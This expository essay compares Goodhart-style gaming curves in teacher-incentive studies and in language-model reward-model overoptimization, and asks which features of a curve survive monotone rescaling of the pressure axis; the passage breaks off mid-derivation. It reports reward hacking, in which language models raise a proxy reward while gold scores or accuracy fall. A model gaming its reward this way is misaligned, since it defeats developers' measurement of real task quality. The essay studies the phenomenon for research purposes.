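# Which features of gaming curves survive monotone rescaling of the pressure axis

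## What is a gaming curve, and what lies along its pressure axis?

A gaming curve is a graph of what happens as people or machines come under growing pressure to raise an imperfect measure. If a school system pays teachers for exam results, a researcher can plot those results, what pupils actually learn, or the amount of cheating against the size of the bonus. If a company trains a language model to score well with an automatic grader, a researcher can plot much the same things against the amount of training. Education researchers, economists and computer scientists all draw such graphs, but the graphs are hard to compare because nobody knows how many dollars of bonus correspond to how many steps of training on the horizontal axis.

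### A school and a language model

In 1998 International Child Support, a Dutch charity, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a list of 100. The prizes, worth about $26 to $51, went to schools whose pupils did well in the district exams or improved the most. The scoring formula gave a very low score to any enrolled pupil who missed an exam. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer compared the 50 schools with the rest of the list in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). By the second year the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the scoring formula, and about two thirds of that lead came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exam. On exams that the charity wrote and tied to no prize, the estimated gain was close to zero. Head teachers reported more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework.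 These results suggest that the gains were limited to the rewarded exams but don't prove it, because the estimates are noisy and the difference between the gains on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant.

In the machine case, a language model answers a prompt by drawing from a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers want to shift that distribution towards good answers, but human judges are slow and expensive. So developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model can then score any answer without a human judge. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores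 them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried both methods of optimising against such a score. Having humans judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its output, the gold score, as the truth. They then trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on its labels and optimised answers against those models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

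Four terms cover both cases. The *proxy* is the measure that an organisation or a training process rewards in place of the intended goal. In Kenya it was the prize formula, and in the experiment by Gao and colleagues it was the trained reward model's score. The *true outcome* is what the proxy stands in for, and researchers need to measure it separately, as with the charity's own exams or the gold score. That measurement is a stand-in too. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as an oracle. *Pressure* is how hard people or a training process push the proxy upwards. A *condition* is a setting that stays fixed while pressure varies. Gao and colleagues drew a separate curve for each size of reward model, so size was a condition. In Kenya the rule about absent pupils was an important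 condition, given where the gains came from.

### Three curves over one axis

Over a single pressure axis one can draw the proxy score, the true outcome or the amount of gaming. *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on a model for legal reasoning, has figures for all three from early in a training run of 476 steps:

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy | "Confidence Theater Score" |
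|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

The last column rates how lawyerly the answers look, which can serve as a rough measure of gaming. The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, so the drop between the first two rows is about five answers. A larger comparison, which tested the model on 320 questions before and after training, is much more reliable. In it, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 changed from wrong to right.

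Gaming is the hardest of the three to measure. Some researchers count instances of it. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago test records for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell the next, and where pupils' answer sheets also matched in suspicious ways. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms a year. Other researchers measure gaming as the difference between two scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put proxy and gold scores on one standardised scale, subtract the gold score from the proxy score and call the result "rent", after the economists' word for income that no real value backs. The subtraction makes sense only because the scores share a scale. Wahi notes that the gap changes whenever someone changes the proxy's units or zero, so one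 should not compare gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibrating them.

The usual starting point for predicting what these curves look like is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a wording in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions concern the link between proxy and true outcome, but neither gives the shape of a curve, which has to be worked out separately.

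The proxy score should rise with pressure, since everyone is trying to raise it. Wahi makes this exact for an ideal optimiser, whose best attainable proxy score cannot fall as its budget grows, because a larger budget includes every option that a smaller one allowed. A real search can still return a lower score at a larger budget. The amount of gaming should rise as well. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, a claim now known as Campbell's law. The claim is only about order, so it can be stated without a unit of pressure.

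The expected shape of the curve is much less definite for the true outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a stage at which further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", which covers both a curve that levels off and one that turns down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls these cases weak and strong Goodhart. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, and more optimisation is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and the expected value of the goal falls. Which regime applies depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often the goal takes very large values.

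So "gaming rises" and "the true outcome peaks" are different claims, and the first can hold without the second. Take the simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for high proxy scores selects partly for luck. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect when goal and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, an extra

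Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

points of the goal. With equal variances that is half a point. The gap between proxy and goal widens without limit, yet the goal never stops rising.

When Wang and colleagues trained small language models against reward models for 600 steps, the gold score levelled off but did not collapse. By the end, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370, and the dip afterwards was not statistically significant. They attribute the plateau to a penalty that kept each model close to its starting point, so a looser penalty might have given a different curve. Wahi cites a case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

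The field uses "overoptimization" for curves on both sides of this difference, so readers have to check which one a writer means. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the word means a regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward overoptimization" for a stall followed by a decline. Wang and colleagues apply the word to their plateau.

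### The axes in use

For people, the most obvious pressure axis is money. Jacob and Levitt mention a Californian policy of bonuses of up to $25,000 per teacher, far more than the best Kenyan prize, a $51 suit. But Kenyan salaries were small too, and Glewwe and colleagues also express the prizes as a share of pay, between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. For comparison, they cite a scheme in Dallas that paid $1,000 a year, or about 39 per cent of an average month's pay in Texas. The Dallas bonus is about twenty times the best Kenyan prize in dollars, but slightly smaller as a share of monthly pay. Among teachers on one salary, the two axes always put bonuses in the same order, because one is the other divided by a constant, but between countries the order can differ.

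The severity of sanctions is another pressure axis, but it has no natural numerical scale. Starting in 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and threatened them with reconstitution. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the Chicago research, whole school staffs in some American states have had to reapply for their jobs after years of dismal results. Most people would rank a forced reapplication as worse than probation, but few would say how many times worse.

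For models, the simplest axes are the n of best-of-n and the number of training steps. Neither records how much the model's behaviour has changed, and for that researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀ for the starting model's distribution over answers and π for the distribution after optimisation. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

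The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI gives a special case in which the system keeps sampling until it gets an answer with some property, then returns that answer. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single sample has the property. If one answer in a hundred has it, the divergence is about 4.6 nats.

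For best-of-n there is a formula, exact when no two answers tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Four samples give a KL of 0.64 nats, 64 give about 3.2, and it takes roughly 60,000 to reach 10. So n and KL put experiments in the same order but space them very differently. The same is true of training steps and KL. The three checkpoints in *Better Call Reward* are 15 steps apart, but their KL divergences are about 0.00093, 0.00198 and 0.00725, which makes the second interval five times as long as the first on the KL axis.

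KL divergence works well as a measure of optimisation within one method, but not between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either score. A tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation between different methods. This also makes it unlikely that KL can be converted into dollars.

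### Sound scales without an exchange rate

None of this makes dollars or nats bad units. To say what exactly is missing, it helps to borrow from the theory of measurement. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a classification of scales, and Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, gave it a formal footing. They sort scales by their admissible transformations, the changes of numbering that lose no information:

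| Scale | Admissible change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | mass |

From this they derive a test for statements. A numerical statement is *meaningful* if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Say that yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. "Today's high is 1.10 times yesterday's" is then true in Fahrenheit. In centigrade the same two days give 37.8 and 43.3, the ratio is 1.15, and the statement is false. It fails the test. A statement about the ratio of two temperature *differences* passes, because the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary unit both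 cancel. (Whether scale types should also dictate which statistics a researcher may compute is an old and separate quarrel.)

Dollars and KL divergence both form ratio scales. Each has a natural zero, and converting dollars to shillings or nats to bits only multiplies the values by a constant. So it is meaningful to say that one bonus is twice another, or that one model has moved twice as many nats as another.

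Suppose bonuses and divergences both produce a common quantity, pressure. A bonus of d dollars produces pressure f(d), and a divergence of k nats produces pressure g(k), so d dollars match k nats when f(d) = g(k). Nobody knows f or g, and we can reasonably assume only that both increase, so that a bigger bonus means more pressure within one setting and a bigger divergence means more pressure within one method of optimisation. Any increasing function might then be the right conversion, even an irregular one. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a transformation that sends 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993. It follows no simple equation, but it preserves order, which is all an ordinal scale requires.

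Dollars and nats are each a ratio scale within their own domain, but only the order of levels carries over between the two. A statement that compares a curve over dollars with a curve over nats therefore has to hold under every *monotone rescaling* of either axis, meaning every relabelling that keeps the order of the levels but may change the distances between them. Even the zeros need not match. A model at zero nats has not changed at all, but a Kenyan teacher offered no prize still worked under a national leaving exam whose results made the front pages.

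The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", which says that once people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the thing it was designed to measure gets worse, and eventually much worse than if they had done nothing. He bases the claim on overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. He extends it to schools that teach to standardised tests, cash bonuses for scientific papers and capitalism as a way of distributing resources, though he concedes that these examples are "possibly facile". The horizontal axis in all these examples is "efficiency", which has no unit.

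Part of this claim passes the test of Suppes and Zinnes. Monotone rescaling of the pressure axis does not change whether "Beyond some level of pressure, more pressure lowers the true outcome" is true, so the statement can be applied to both schools and language models. "Schools reach that level sooner than language models do" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how to convert between their pressure scales. "Much worse" raises a further problem, with the units of the vertical axis. Glewwe and colleagues describe the units of test scores as arbitrary and express scores in standard deviations, and Gao and colleagues recentre their reward scores for a similar reason. The Kenyan trial cannot settle whether even the meaningful part of the claim holds for schools, because it compared schools with prizes and schools without, and two levels of pressure cannot show a peak between them.

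## Which features of a single curve survive every monotone rescaling?

Some claims about a gaming curve stay true on every pressure axis that keeps the levels in order. To find them, let f(p) be the height of the curve at pressure p, where p runs from a lowest level a to a highest level b. The height may be the proxy score, the true outcome or the amount of gaming, since the argument is the same for all three. A monotone rescaling is a continuous, strictly increasing function φ that gives each level p a new label q = φ(p). The relabelled curve is

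g(q) = f(φ⁻¹(q)),

where φ⁻¹ turns a new label back into the old one. Relabelling does not change the outcome at any level, so g(φ(p)) = f(p). The conversion from the n of best-of-n to KL divergence is an example of such a φ. It moves a gold score measured at 64 samples to about 3.2 nats and leaves its height alone.

Much of the relevant mathematics comes from work on signals that run at varying speeds, such as heartbeats, where monotone rescaling is called time warping. Curry (2017), in *The Fiber of the Persistence Map for Functions on the Interval*, calls two curves "graph-equivalent" when a φ of this kind turns one into the other.

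Narens (1981), in *On the Scales of Measurement*, calls a scale n-point homogeneous if its admissible changes can move any n points to any other n points in the same order. Temperature allows this for two points, since choosing numbers for freezing and boiling fixes every other temperature. On an ordinal scale, φ can do this for any number of points, so the positions of pressure levels carry no information beyond their order.

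### Features that survive

The proofs need only two facts: g(φ(p)) = f(p), and p₁ < p₂ exactly when φ(p₁) < φ(p₂).

- If f rises throughout, so does g. Take any two new labels q₁ < q₂ and go back to the old levels p₁ < p₂. Since f rises, f(p₁) < f(p₂), and therefore g(q₁) < g(q₂). For a falling curve, reverse the inequality between the outcomes.
- The values at both ends stay the same, because φ sends the lowest level to the lowest label and the highest level to the highest label. So if the curve ends below its start on one axis, it does so on all of them.
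- An interior peak remains an interior peak. The two curves take exactly the same values, so they have the same highest value. If f reaches it somewhere strictly between a and b and at neither end, g reaches it strictly between φ(a) and φ(b) and at neither end.
- The number, order and heights of all peaks and troughs stay the same. At a local peak, f is at least as high as everywhere in some interval around it. φ turns that interval into another interval, over which g takes the same values, so g has a local peak of the same height there. Troughs work the same way, and φ keeps all the turns in order.

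Anything calculated from these heights also survives. If the true outcome starts at 50, peaks at 70 and ends at 40, it gains 20 points on every rescaled axis and then loses 30, one and a half times the gain.

The proofs assume a single φ for the whole curve, which may not hold for an average over schools or training runs. Suppose that over five levels of bonus one school's true outcome goes 40, 70, 50, 45, 40 and another's goes 40, 45, 50, 70, 40. With straight lines between the levels, each curve has one peak of 70, and each is an exact rescaling of the other. Their average goes 40, 57.5, 50, 57.5, 40, with two peaks, both well below 70. *Peak-Persistence Diagrams for Estimating Shapes and Functions from Noisy Data* (Kim, Dasgupta and Srivastava, 2023) makes the general point that the average of many warped copies of a curve does not in general approach the original, even if the warps average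 out to no change. The individual curves may therefore have a different number of peaks from their average.

### The complete list of invariants

If a continuous curve is made of finitely many pieces, each strictly rising or strictly falling, every feature that survives rescaling is determined by the curve's values at its start, at each turn and at its end, listed in order. Two such curves are rescalings of each other if and only if their lists are the same.

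The previous proofs show that rescaling never changes the list. For the converse, suppose f and g have the same list v₀, v₁, …, vₘ. On its i-th piece, f goes from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ without turning, so it takes every value in between exactly once. The same is true of g on its own i-th piece. For each level p in the i-th piece of f, let φ(p) be the one level q in the i-th piece of g where g(q) = f(p).

This φ is increasing on each piece. If f and g both rise there, a higher p gives a higher value, which g reaches at a higher q. If both fall, a higher p gives a lower value, which g also reaches at a higher q. Neighbouring pieces of φ agree where they meet, because φ sends the i-th turn of f to the i-th turn of g. Together, they form a strictly increasing function that takes every value of q, so it has no jumps. By construction, g(φ(p)) = f(p), which completes the proof.

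A small invented example shows the construction at work. Let the true outcome over a bonus of p dollars be

f(p) = 50 + p up to p = 20, then 70 − 3(p − 20)/8 up to p = 100,

and over q nats of optimisation let it be

g(q) = 50 + 5q² up to q = 2, then 70 − 10(q − 2) up to q = 5.

Both curves have the list 50, 70, 40. Setting the rising pieces equal gives φ(p) = √(p/5), and setting the falling pieces equal gives φ(p) = 2 + 3(p − 20)/80.

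| Bonus p | True outcome | Matching level q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 1 |
| 20 | 70 | 2 |
| 60 | 55 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 |

An outcome of 55 occurs twice on each curve, once on the rise and once on the fall, and the construction pairs rise with rise and fall with fall. The curves also match exactly at every level in between. This match is not evidence that a $20 bonus exerts the same pressure as 2 nats, because the construction would have produced a conversion for any two curves with this list.

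*Shape-Constrained Univariate Density Estimation* (Dasgupta, Pati and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this theorem for probability densities. The area under a density must equal 1, so warping it also requires rescaling its height, and only the ratios between heights survive. The paper also shows that there is only one φ for each pair of curves, and that φ may have kinks at the turns. In the dollar example, the slope of φ drops from 0.05 to 0.0375 at the peak. More features would survive if only smooth rescalings were allowed, such as whether a peak is rounded or sharp. But the assumption that more dollars mean more pressure gives no reason to rule out kinks.

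Curry uses the same piece-by-piece argument for curves with a trough at each end, and explains why the end values matter. Removing the final rise after a curve's last trough does not change a summary built from troughs and the peaks that join them, but the shortened curve is not a rescaling of the original because it ends at a different height.

The order of the list matters too. Topologists often summarise a curve by a "barcode", which pairs each trough with the height at which it merges with a deeper one but leaves out the troughs' order from left to right. Curry's example has troughs at heights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last three merge at heights 7, 6 and 5. By Curry's formula, 48 curves that start and end in a trough share this barcode, and no two are rescalings of each other.

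By the theorem, any two curves with the same list share every feature that survives all monotone rescalings. The list therefore determines every other invariant feature.

### Why a good match shows so little

A strictly rising curve has no turns, so its list contains only its start and end values. Any two strictly rising curves with the same start and end values therefore match perfectly after rescaling, even if one shows exam scores against bonuses and the other shows a reward model's score against training steps. If a researcher also standardises the curves to run from 0 to 1, all strictly rising curves match. A perfect overlay therefore shows only that both curves rise and, if they were not standardised, that they cover the same range.

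An approximate match can show even less, because a fit that is close on average can miss an interior peak. Suppose one curve rises from 50 to 70, while another rises from 50 to 90 and then falls back to 70. Their lists differ, so no φ makes them equal. But a φ can squeeze the second curve's excursion above 70 into the last hundredth of the axis and match the rest almost exactly. The average squared gap is then about 4 at most, which is a root-mean-square gap of 2 points, and a narrower squeeze makes it arbitrarily small. The largest vertical gap is a better test here, because it stays at 20 points or more under every φ.

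Statisticians call this the pinching effect. Kim and colleagues describe two ways to deal with it. The first is to penalise large departures of φ from "no change". That makes sense for two heartbeats, which are both measured in seconds, but no rescaling between dollars and nats counts as "no change". The second is to compare the signed square roots of the two curves' slopes. Squaring these values for either curve and adding them up along the axis gives that curve's total rise and fall, which does not shrink when φ squeezes an excursion into a sliver. This avoids pinching, but an unrestricted φ will still line up random bumps in noisy data and create false peaks.

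### Flat stretches, jumps and merged levels

A flat stretch stays flat under rescaling, but φ can give it any length. Dasgupta and colleagues allow for this by describing a shape as a sequence of rising, falling and flat pieces. The theorem still holds if the sequence records where the flat pieces come, but φ is no longer unique, because any increasing map from one flat stretch onto the corresponding one works.

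A plateau survives rescaling only if it is exactly flat. If a gold score that seems to have levelled off, like those of Wang and colleagues, is still rising by a hundredth of a point, some rescaling spreads that last hundredth across most of the axis, and the curve appears to rise steadily. Defining a plateau by height alone doesn't help, because every continuous curve, however steep, stays within one point of its final value from some pressure level onwards.

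Jumps and their sizes also survive. For example, a school's behaviour may change abruptly when its scores fall below the cut-off for probation. No continuous φ can turn a smooth rise from 50 to 70 into a curve that jumps from 55 to 65 on the way, because the smooth curve takes the value 60 and the other never does. For curves with jumps, the list has to include the values at and on either side of each jump. If φ itself jumps, some values on the new scale correspond to no level on the old one. The new curve then has a gap, and a line drawn across it would represent levels that nobody observed.

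A φ that merges levels causes more serious trouble, as when a researcher replaces exact bonuses with "low" and "high". Merging is safe only where the curve is flat. For example, three levels might have true outcomes of 50, 70 and 40. If the researcher merges the upper two and averages their outcomes, the sequence becomes 50, 55 and the true outcome seems to rise. If the researcher merges the lower two instead, the sequence becomes 60, 40 and the true outcome seems to fall. The interior peak disappears in both cases.

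Splitting a level does no such harm. Diehl, Ebrahimi-Fard and Tapia (2019), in *Time-warping invariants of multidimensional time series*, study sequences that may "stutter", meaning that a value may repeat before the next one. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) treats two sequences as equivalent when removing consecutive repeats can reduce both to the same sequence. For example, 50, 50, 70, 40 and 50, 70, 70, 70, 40 are equivalent because both reduce to 50, 70, 40. A φ that may merge equal neighbours can therefore delete a plateau, so plateaus are invariant features only if φ must be strictly increasing.

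### A missing zero and a window that stops too soon

The start of a curve is its value at the lowest pressure in the data, which may not be its value under no pressure. For example, the Kenyan schools without prizes still faced a national exam. Suppose the full true-outcome curve has the list 50, 70, 60, which ends above its start. A study whose lowest level already has an outcome of 65 would find 65, 70, 60, which ends below its start. Relabelling the pressure axis can't change whether a curve ends below its start, but leaving out the lowest levels can. Testing Sohl-Dickstein's claim that people end up worse off than if they had done nothing therefore requires observing what happens when they do nothing.

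A study may also stop before the peak. If a best-of-n experiment stops at 64 samples but the gold score would not peak until a KL of 5 nats, the measured curve rises throughout, whether plotted against n or KL, and no rescaling can reveal the later fall. The absence of a peak therefore applies only to the range studied.

Later data cannot remove an observed fall, but the curve may later rise above the value it fell from. A curve with outcomes 50, 70, 60, in order of increasing pressure, has an interior peak at 70. If the outcome then rises to 80 under further pressure, 70 is still a local peak, but the curve's highest value is now at the highest pressure.

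### Pressure without an upper limit

Sometimes pressure has no highest level, as with the number of samples in an idealised best-of-n experiment. The limit L that f(p) approaches as p grows without bound, if there is one, then takes the place of the end value. This limit survives rescaling because, for any margin of error, there is a level P beyond which f stays within that margin of L, and the rescaled curve stays within the same margin beyond φ(P). If a curve instead grows without bound or keeps swinging between the same two heights, the rescaled curve does too. When a curve with a limit has finitely many pieces, each strictly rising or falling, the start, the turning values and the limit again form a complete list.

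A monotone rescaling can change the speed of approach and can make an infinite axis finite. For example, φ(p) = p/(1 + p) maps all pressures from zero upwards into the interval from 0 to 1, without reaching 1. If the second scale continues past 1, its levels of 1 and above correspond to no pressure on the first scale, and the outcome there need not be L.

### A finite number of levels

Studies measure the outcome at a finite number of levels, k. Only the sequence of k outcomes survives rescaling, because φ can move the levels to any other k positions in the same order. The three early accuracy figures from *Better Call Reward* form the same sequence whether they are plotted against training steps or KL divergence. The spacing of the points and the lines between them add no other invariant features.

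The sequence contains more information than its turning values, but some of the extra detail depends on which levels the researcher chose. Diehl and colleagues build invariants from the increments, the changes from one value to the next. One such invariant is the sum of the squared increments. For 50, 70, 40 it is 400 + 900 = 1,300, and repeating the 70 does not change it. But if a second researcher adds a level between the first two and finds an outcome of 60, the sum becomes 100 + 100 + 900 = 1,100. The total rise and fall is 50 points with or without the extra level. The turning values are therefore safer than the full sequence for comparing studies that chose different levels, as long as no turn between two levels goes unmeasured.

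### When the outcome scale is only ordinal too

So far the heights have been on a fixed scale, but it may be that only their order is meaningful. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to pick the best one, so learning any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough.

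The spacing of the scores depends partly on the assumed relationship between score differences and preference rates. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between their scores. Under this formula, a preference rate of 73 per cent corresponds to a difference of 1 and a rate of 98 per cent to a difference of 4. Sun and colleagues also describe a version based on the normal distribution, in which the difference for 98 per cent is only about 3.4 times the difference for 73 per cent.

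Let ψ be any strictly increasing change of the outcome scale. The curve then becomes

g(q) = ψ(f(φ⁻¹(q))).

The turning points keep their rank order but not their heights. Sorea (2019), in *Constructing Separable Arnold Snakes of Morse Polynomials*, gives the turning values 3, 1, 4, −1, 6 as an example, with ranks 3, 2, 4, 1, 5. This alternating pattern is called an Arnold snake, after Vladimir Arnold. In 1992 Arnold proved that, for polynomials whose turning values are all different, the number of snakes equals the number of essentially different curves.

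The ranks, including any ties, are again a complete description. If two lists have the same ranks, some ψ turns one into the other, and the earlier construction then supplies φ. Marichal, Mesiar and Rückschlossová add in *A Complete Description of Comparison Meaningful Functions* that if a scale has a fixed floor or ceiling, such as 0 or 100 per cent, a value at that limit has to stay there, so being at the limit also survives.

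Whether a curve has an interior peak and whether it ends below its start depend only on the order of its outcomes, so these features survive both rescalings. Curves that rise to a single peak and then fall come in just three kinds, which end above, below or level with their start. The lists 50, 70, 40 and 50, 51, 10 are of the same kind, although the first curve falls 30 points from its peak and the second falls 41. It is therefore still meaningful to say that a curve ends worse than it started, but not that it ends much worse.

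There is a catch when each point on the curve is an average. The argument applies ψ to the averages, but an ordinal scale allows ψ to change the individual scores before anyone averages them. Suppose a model gives two answers at each of three levels of pressure:

| Pressure | Scores | Mean score | Mean of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 and 5 | 5 | 25 |
| High | 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 32.5 |

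The mean score has an interior peak. Squaring the scores preserves their order, but the mean of the squares rises throughout. A power of 1.4 is enough to remove the peak.

Economists have argued about the same problem in surveys of happiness, where people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that standard methods cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the variances are exactly equal, because otherwise some transformation of the scale reverses the result. In all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined, the data rejected the conditions for a ranking that holds on every scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) accepts that such reversals often exist but questions whether every increasing transformation deserves equal weight, since strongly non-linear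 ones seem less plausible. This reply is reasonable when there is evidence about how people use the scale. Applying it to a reward model's score would require similar evidence about the score's spacing.

Some peaks in averages are sure to survive every ψ even without such evidence. If, for every cut-off, the share of answers scoring above it is at least as large at level A as at level B, then the mean at A stays at least as high as the mean at B under every ψ. Researchers can also plot the median score of an odd number of answers instead of the mean. Marichal and colleagues prove that the continuous summaries whose comparisons survive every ψ are constants or increasing or decreasing functions of combinations of maxima and minima. Unlike the mean, the median is such a combination.

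This problem doesn't arise when answers are marked right or wrong. ψ can only replace the two marks with two others, and right answers still get the higher one, so the mean rises and falls with the share of right answers. A peak in accuracy therefore survives every change of the outcome scale, while a peak in the mean gold score might not.

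## Why do curvature, fitted formulas and peak locations depend on the axis?

Besides a curve's turning values, researchers usually report a formula that fits the curve, whether it bends upwards or downwards, and how much pressure it takes to reach the peak. All three depend on the choice of pressure axis. The best-known formulas come from the reward-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, who fitted one to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning. A change of axis can turn one formula into the other, even though they look like different laws.

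### The experiment behind the formulas

Gao and colleagues' gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from earlier work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the researchers always labeled the answer that the gold model scored higher as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

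They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the average gold score R at each KL divergence, with the starting model's average set to 0. Writing d for √KL, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β determine the early rise and the later fall. They change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the proxy, although a single α worked for every size in reinforcement learning. This smooth trend let the researchers estimate the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

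They found both formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the new formula was much worse at predicting scores at high KL. They also tried d(α − βdᵞ), which has an extra constant γ. The best fits had a small γ, which makes this formula close to the logarithmic one, because (dᵞ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ goes to zero. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A straight line in d looked about right but fitted poorly.

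The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

### Why the square root of KL?

Gao and colleagues used √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. The argument comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which reward-model scores plotted against √KL during training formed a nearly straight line. Suppose a model gives a good answer, worth 1, or a bad answer, worth 0, with equal probability. If training raises the probability of the good answer from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε, the average reward rises by ε, while the KL divergence is about 2ε². A shift of 0.05 produces a KL of about 0.005 nats and a shift of 0.1 produces about 0.02, so doubling the gain quadruples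 the KL, which makes the gain proportional to √KL.

The same reasoning applies to any small change in a model that nobody has yet optimised for the reward. We have no reason to expect such a model to be at a maximum of the reward, so a small shift in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to the size of the shift. KL is at its minimum, zero, at the starting model, so it grows with the square of the shift.

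For larger changes there is an upper limit of the same form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves it for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2KL). A KL of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations of reward, and a gain of 4 standard deviations requires at least 8 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a √KL limit holds whenever the reward under the starting model has sub-Gaussian tails, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under some normal distribution.

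The square root can disappear when rewards have heavier tails. Suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the system selects on the true reward. The average reward of the best of n answers is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about log n + 0.58. Since KL is about log n − 1 for large n, the gain over a single answer is about KL + 0.58, which is a straight line when plotted against KL. The argument for √KL thus depends on small changes or on assumptions about the reward's distribution. It also doesn't apply to dollars, so it gives no reason to plot a school's results against the square root of the bonus.

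### Two formulas, one shape

Take the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values chosen to keep the numbers simple:

R(d) = d − d²/4.

The curve's slope is 1 − d/2, so it peaks at d = 2, where its height is 1. At d = 2, the KL is 4 nats and n is about 147. The curve returns to 0 at d = 4 and keeps falling without limit.

Now take the reinforcement-learning formula with α = β = 1:

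R(d) = d(1 − log d).

As d approaches 0, so does R. The slope is −log d, which is positive below d = 1 and negative above it, so this curve also peaks at height 1. It returns to 0 at d = e, about 2.72, and then falls without limit as well.

Both curves start at 0, rise to 1 and fall without limit, so a monotone rescaling should turn one into the other. To find it, let r be the value of d on the reinforcement-learning curve and b the matching value on the best-of-n curve. The best-of-n formula can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − b/2)², and setting this equal to r(1 − log r) gives

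b = 2 ± 2√(1 − r(1 − log r)),

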